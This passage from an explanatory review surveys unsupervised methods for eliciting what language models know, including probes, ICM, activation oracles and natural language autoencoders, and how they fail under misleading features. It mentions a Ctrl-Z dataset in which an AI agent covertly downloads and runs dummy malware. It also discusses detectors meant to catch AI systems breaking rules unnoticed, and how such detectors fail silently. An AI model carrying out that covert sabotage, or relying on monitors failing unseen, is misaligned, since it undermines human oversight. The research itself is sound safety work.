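Each ensemble combines 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that even if the most prominent feature isn't truth, one of the others will be. The unsupervised version reverses a probe's sign before adding it if the probe disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. In the other version, a probe's weight depends on its AUROC on the easy questions. With the published settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 gets about 20 times the weight of one at chance.

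#### Features more prominent than truth

The team gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and made a randomly chosen one stand out. In one version, they added a statement to the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and writing the solution in the past or future tense by less than two.

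The professor test has the same ambiguity as the earlier experiment with Alice's opinion. A probe may detect only that a number in the solution matches the professor's. A professor's answer is also normally good evidence, so it's reasonable for a method to give it weight, even though the professor's answers in this test were random.

The other tests used features that occur in ordinary data. LIAR contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method picked out leaning when the prompt asked about it. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except the ensembles of PCA directions still matched political leaning more closely than accuracy.

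On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the team asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Only bootstrapped prompting produced labels that clearly matched sexual explicitness better than toxicity. The labels from all the other methods, including the PCA ensembles that had succeeded on LIAR, matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. A different method worked on each dataset, and without labels a user could not have known which to choose.

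Cluster normalisation, which in 2024 had recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to random words, didn't noticeably help CCS or PCA in the professor test.

#### Unbalanced training data

The team varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from none to all, again with the 8B model. Several methods did better than theory suggests. If every solution is wrong, normalisation should remove the difference that CCS and PCA need, yet both did at least as well as they had on balanced data. With only correct solutions, both did much worse, as expected.

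Canavan and colleagues called the good result surprising and did not explain it. Wrong solutions may vary in how wrong they look, since some go wrong in the first line and others only at the end. Activations could then still vary along a direction for correctness after normalisation has removed their average. Correct solutions may vary less in this way.

The more realistic test went badly. It used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands from a dataset called Ctrl-Z, in which an AI agent either does only its assigned task or also downloads and runs dummy malware. The task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that were 50, 99 or 100 per cent safe. When 99 or 100 per cent were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. That probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers, so the proportion of safe sequences could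 not affect it. But it scored just 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 if half the training data were safe.

Accuracy was low even with balanced data. In a post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this partly to other prominent features, such as answer length. A method could also rank some sequences correctly just by recognising the style of a weaker model, which wrote at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

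#### Questions that deserve uncertainty

For the last test, the team mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively right answer, such as that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. A good method should give the solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between. The team measured this with relative confidence, where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for those on politics, and μ for their averages:

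relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Three invented cases show what it measures.

| What the method does | Var(G) | Var(P) | Difference in averages | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is confident only about mathematics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Treats both kinds of claim alike | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Mainly separates mathematics from politics | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10% |

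On Llama 3.1 70B, some methods were good at ranking correct mathematical answers above incorrect ones, with AUROCs over 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60 per cent. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting labeled all the liberal answers as correct. Only the ceiling methods could learn to be uncertain, because their training data marked the political claims as having no definite answer.

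The mixture is artificial, and the team acknowledged that the contrast between the two kinds of text was an easy feature to find. But that doesn't explain away the bootstrapping result, because the method treated a political outlook as a matter of fact. People are already using these methods on such questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to three sets of moral judgements.

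No method did well on all three problems. Ensembles and combined losses sometimes helped, but not reliably.

### Failing without anyone noticing

Shrivastava and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could see the accuracy of their ICM labels fall from 75 to 46 per cent. Someone using ICM for its intended purpose would have received a complete set of labels with no sign that about half were wrong. The team pointed out that such a user also could not have stopped the search when accuracy was highest. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure. Their example is a company that uses unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. Nobody can test the detector on real cases, so the company might discover its defects only after a disaster.

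The obvious precautions would catch only some failures. Running several methods and looking for disagreement would help on some datasets, but on LIAR almost all of them followed political leaning, so their agreement would have been misleading. Mixing in questions with known answers would reveal a general breakdown, but not a method that tracks popular opinion, because popular opinion is mostly right on the questions people can answer.

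Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend developing new methods on datasets with problems deliberately built in. A commenter on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would make the smallest possible fix, adding some training data about each known problem until the benchmark score looked acceptable. A member of the team replied that a simple fix would be welcome if it solved 90 per cent of the problem across many realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, and did not exploit differences between the tests and reality.

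### Translating activations into text

Other methods again use the activations but produce sentences instead of a yes or no. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary words and adds a question. Oracles matched or beat other interpretability methods on model-auditing tests. But they need training questions with known answers, so they have the same problem as labeled probes when the questions go beyond what people know.

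Activation oracles can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a 2026 study, describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that were trained further. An oracle's failure to mention a belief is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

Natural language autoencoders, developed at Anthropic, need no labels. One copy of the model turns an activation into an English description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the descriptions preserve about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

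This objective deserves the same suspicion as the CCS loss because it compares one list of numbers with another and does not measure whether the description is true. A false sentence can score well if the second copy has learned which activation usually goes with it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make such claims rarer.

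Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal latent knowledge, show that a hint has misled the model, or expose a fabrication that the model did not admit. Performance on every test improved early in training but later got worse on some, so a better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description. They also extended the method to use several layers and positions at once, and they reduced the number of false claims. Unlike the early work on CCS, their work measures the training objective and the goal separately.

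### Questions that a proof checker can settle

Wen and colleagues used the blogger task as a partial way to test elicitation beyond human knowledge, which seems to require answers that nobody has. The bloggers had stated their gender, so correct answers existed, but five recruited annotators could guess it from the writing only 60 per cent of the time. ICM reached 80 per cent, which is evidence that a method can elicit an ability that people lack. However, the task does not include a widespread false belief that could compete with the truth, and the follow-up team found that the model was already about 75 per cent accurate without any examples.

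In 2026, the podcast host Daniel Filan challenged readers to get Claude to complete an Ancient Greek exercise without errors. *My Unsupervised Elicitation Challenge* let them give Claude any textbook, but not the answers, and barred them from using their own knowledge of Greek. According to Filan's retrospective, nothing worked until a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved the exercise on its first attempt. The earlier failures could mean that readers had not found the right prompt or that the older models did not know enough Greek, and the challenge can't show which.

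Mathematics now offers a stricter test, because in 2026 models proved results that no human had proved, and proof checkers confirmed them. These programs verify every step of a formal proof, so they can provide correct labels that don't come from human opinion.

Researchers could test an elicitation method on mathematical statements that were unsettled when the model's training ended, though no published study appears to have done so. They would record the method's answers, then have a stronger system try to prove or refute each statement. A checker would confirm each proof or refutation before anyone scored the answers.

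Famous conjectures would be poor test questions. There are too few of them to rule out luck, since someone guessing at 20 true-or-false statements would get 14 or more right about 6 per cent of the time. Experts may also guess correctly before anyone has a proof, so a method that only repeated expert opinion could pass. Several hundred minor statements would be better, especially ones on which experts are divided or turn out to be wrong.

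If a model can write out a proof, the checker can verify it directly, so there is no need to elicit the model's knowledge. The test should therefore use a model that has to answer at once, without working through the problem. The method may still fail because the model doesn't know the answer. Training a supervised probe on half of the newly settled statements and testing it on the other half would help check this, because a probe that succeeds shows that the activations contained the answer.

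The statements would need controls as well. The ones a system proves may look different from the ones it refutes, so researchers should check how well a simple classifier can tell them apart by wording alone. They should also use older theorems to decide beforehand which of the method's two labels means "true". A proof checker confirms only the formal version of a statement, so a person still has to make sure this version means the same as the question the model answered.

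A success would show that a method can work beyond human knowledge in mathematics, where people rarely reward a model for a comforting answer. One commenter on ICM, who later supervised the follow-up work, said their enthusiasm would depend on how it handles cases where a model knows both what people want to hear and that it is false. Researchers could test a version of this by adding to each statement a professor's confident opinion that is right only half the time. If the method agreed with the proofs where the professor was wrong, it would have passed a test that combines superhuman questions with a misleading human view.
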